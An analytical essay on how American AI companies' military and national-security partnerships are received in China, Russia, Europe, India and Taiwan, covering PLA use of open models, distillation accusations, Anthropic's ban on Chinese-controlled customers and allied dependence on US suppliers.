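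Qi's distinction matters because better information about each other's intentions could calm both sides if they only wanted to be safe, but it won't be enough if they also want an advantage. Qi still recommends a communication channel for the narrow purpose of checking whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, faked or spreading before anyone retaliates. That could keep an accident from becoming a war, even if it didn't slow the competition.

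### Whether the partnerships changed Chinese policy

China's military AI program predates the US developers' turn to national-security work. Xi called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces in his report to the October 2017 Communist Party congress, six months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven and more than six years before OpenAI changed its policy. Qi links the effort to two long-standing goals, a basically modernized military by 2035 and a world-class one by the middle of the century. *PLA Daily* wrote about using AI to develop weapons in April 2024, before Anthropic and Meta loosened their rules.

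Ties between the PLA and Chinese AI companies have become more visible since then. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents that pointed to military use of DeepSeek's models. A report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, covered the models' use by the military and the police. Reuters could not verify all the procurement notices that Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

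The House committees went further in November 2026, citing procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. They also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of the developer Zhipu, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committees want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, so they had a reason to emphasize the connection.

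Military use of a model is also weak evidence of a partnership with its developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download, so the PLA could install them without asking either company, as Chinese researchers did with Meta's Llama.

Beijing has not publicly cited the American partnerships as a reason for any of this, and it doesn't seem to have cited them when limiting the use of US technology. PLA affiliates want Huawei's chips, but US export controls are a simpler explanation. Cai Cuihong, another Fudan scholar, traces American pressure on Chinese technology to Trump's first term, when Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist (Fudan University, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, 2026).

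The partnerships may still have influenced decisions inside the PLA, which rarely explains its purchases. Chinese officers will have noticed how heavily the US military relied on Maven in Iran, and someone has very likely used this to ask for a larger budget. On the public evidence, though, the partnerships gave Beijing something to criticize and at most sped up policy work already under way.

### Chinese military researchers and American models

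Chinese military research also drew on American AI. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military tool they had built on Llama 2 13B, an older and fairly small Meta model. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Reuters reported on the paper that November. Dawn carried its reporting as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), and the Ghanaian Times carried a version with more detail on the model.

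The researchers finished their paper about five months before Meta opened Llama to US national-security agencies, so American military use of Llama can't have provoked ChatBIT. News about ChatBIT may, however, have affected the timing of Meta's announcement.

RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute, saw a problem common to China and the United States. It discussed ChatBIT alongside Meta's decision and noted that China "is not alone" in using open models for strategic advantage. Once a developer publishes a model, either country's military can adapt it.

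Keeping models closed has not stopped Chinese military researchers from using them either. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that these researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own defense systems (Baptista, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). In this method, called distillation, a developer prompts one model many times and uses its answers to train another.

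Commercial developers in China have reportedly done this on a much larger scale. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner cited Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Toner, 2026). China's commerce ministry calls such accusations groundless and says many US companies have distilled Chinese models.

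The Reuters findings weaken the idea that Chinese military AI is simply a response to American military AI. But they don't show that the PLA depends on American models. Chinese developers now produce strong models of their own, and a research paper or patent may never lead to a system that soldiers use.

### Bans on Chinese-controlled customers

In September 2025, two months after its Pentagon award, Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from using its models. Unlike its limits on weapons and surveillance, this ban depends on who owns the customer rather than what the customer wants to do. A Chinese-owned company would lose access even if it wanted Claude only for a shopping website.

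Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies from using its products, arguing that they could have to share what they learn with the Chinese government. To Beijing, the ban looks like a declaration of loyalty to the United States. Dario Amodei encouraged that reading in February 2026, when he told the Pentagon how much revenue Anthropic had given up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The ban seems a stronger sign of allegiance than a military contract, which can end, because Anthropic itself chose to turn away paying customers over their nationality.

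The distillation charges reinforced this impression. Anthropic published them on February 23, during its dispute with the Pentagon, and presented distillation as a risk to US national security. Researchers at Fudan University noticed that Anthropic used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr called the announcement a lobbying document meant to help Anthropic in the contract talks. The timing makes this suspicion understandable, but the charges could be true even if they were useful to Anthropic.

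Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon therefore won it little sympathy in China. ChinaTalk describes Anthropic as a company that Washington considers too "woke" to trust and Beijing considers the most hawkish in AI. According to a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, Anthropic feared the spread of powerful AI in general, and so drew "red lines in both directions". That fear explains the company's behavior better than simple loyalty to the US government does, since Anthropic kept two of its limits and lost its military contracts as a result.

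Another Guancha column concluded that open models are safer. It cited Anthropic's claim to have traced accounts to researchers at particular Chinese laboratories as a reminder of how much a developer can learn about people who use a model on its servers. An open model does prevent this kind of monitoring, but only if people run it on their own computers instead of through its developer's service.

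Washington views Chinese companies similarly. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of "Chinese military companies", citing links to the state and the PLA. As each government continues to treat the other's AI companies as part of the other's military, it becomes harder for any of these companies to sell to both.

### Russia

Russia has contributed little of substance to this debate, though its government may have said more elsewhere. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) covered the Pentagon's expanded list in its Chinese edition, but the view it reported was that of a Chinese financial commentator, Zhang Jie. Zhang argued that the United States had already turned its own civilian technology to military purposes and so assumed that Chinese companies could do the same.

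### Allies as customers

Allied governments have less reason to fear that the companies will help attack them, but their dependence on the companies is a problem. The supply-chain-risk designation mainly concerned American agencies and contractors. In June 2026, however, the United States separately ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight, as Constantin recounts. India is a US partner, not a treaty ally, but a treaty ally's developers would have had no obvious way to prevent the same thing.

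Trump's memorandum that month, NSPM-11, made the imbalance plainer. It sought to stop suppliers from cutting off the US military, while Washington could still impose that kind of sudden loss on others. An allied army that buys the same model would need its own guarantee, and a US company might be unable to honor one if Washington ordered it to stop supplying that army.

The Council on Foreign Relations published an essay titled *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs worked with Austria's defense ministry on *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis whose themes include "managed dependency".

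The French developer Mistral has been building models for defense. Zhou describes a €20 billion European fund for large AI computing centers and a policy of using a wider range of models, including open Chinese ones, to rely less on any single American supplier. Zhou has an interest in presenting Chinese models as the answer, but admits that Europe still depends heavily on American capital and buys 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia.

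Anxiety about dependence predates the Anthropic dispute, so the dispute can't explain all of this. Some setbacks in allied AI also have causes that aren't political. In April 2026, according to Zhou, OpenAI paused a large computing project in northeast England because of electricity prices and slow grid connections. In none of these cases did an allied defense ministry drop a US model because of what happened to Anthropic.

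European suppliers would not necessarily be more independent of the governments they serve. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national-security purposes. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a European developer refusing a military use would have only its contract to rely on. Buying from Mistral would protect France from decisions made in Washington, but Mistral would still be exposed to decisions by the French government.

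### The case for closer ties

Taiwan has the strongest reason to want American AI companies close to the Pentagon, because it would need US help in a war with China. Pei-Shiue Hsieh of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research argues that ethical objections restrain only democracies. In a passage translated by ChinaTalk, Hsieh asked whether the world would be safer if Anthropic's resistance had spread and Silicon Valley had abandoned defense work again while China put AI into every kind of weapon.

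Hsieh compares this to the treaty that kept the United States from building intermediate-range missiles while China, which had not joined it, built many. The comparison doesn't fit the Anthropic case very well, because the treaty bound the whole US government, whereas Anthropic's limits covered one supplier's product and the Pentagon soon had other suppliers. Hsieh also assumes that China would face no restraint at all, but Chinese writers do debate the risks. In February 2025, Zhu Qichao asked in the *People's Daily* who would be responsible when an AI weapon makes a mistake. It is unclear whether such debates limit what the PLA does.

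A more modest version of Hsieh's argument is persuasive. If the US military uses AI to defend Taiwan, Taiwan is better off when the models work well and the supplier doesn't withdraw them during a crisis. A developer under contract to the Pentagon is more likely to meet both conditions than one that avoids military work. Meta made a related argument when it extended Llama to key allies in 2025. Allies that download Llama also don't have to worry about a remote shutdown.

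This kind of reliability depends on Washington sharing the ally's goals. A Taiwanese Substack author who writes as Future Lin worried about the many Taiwanese AI startups that hope to sell to the US government. Lin thinks they must now decide in advance what they would do if Washington demanded something they considered wrong.
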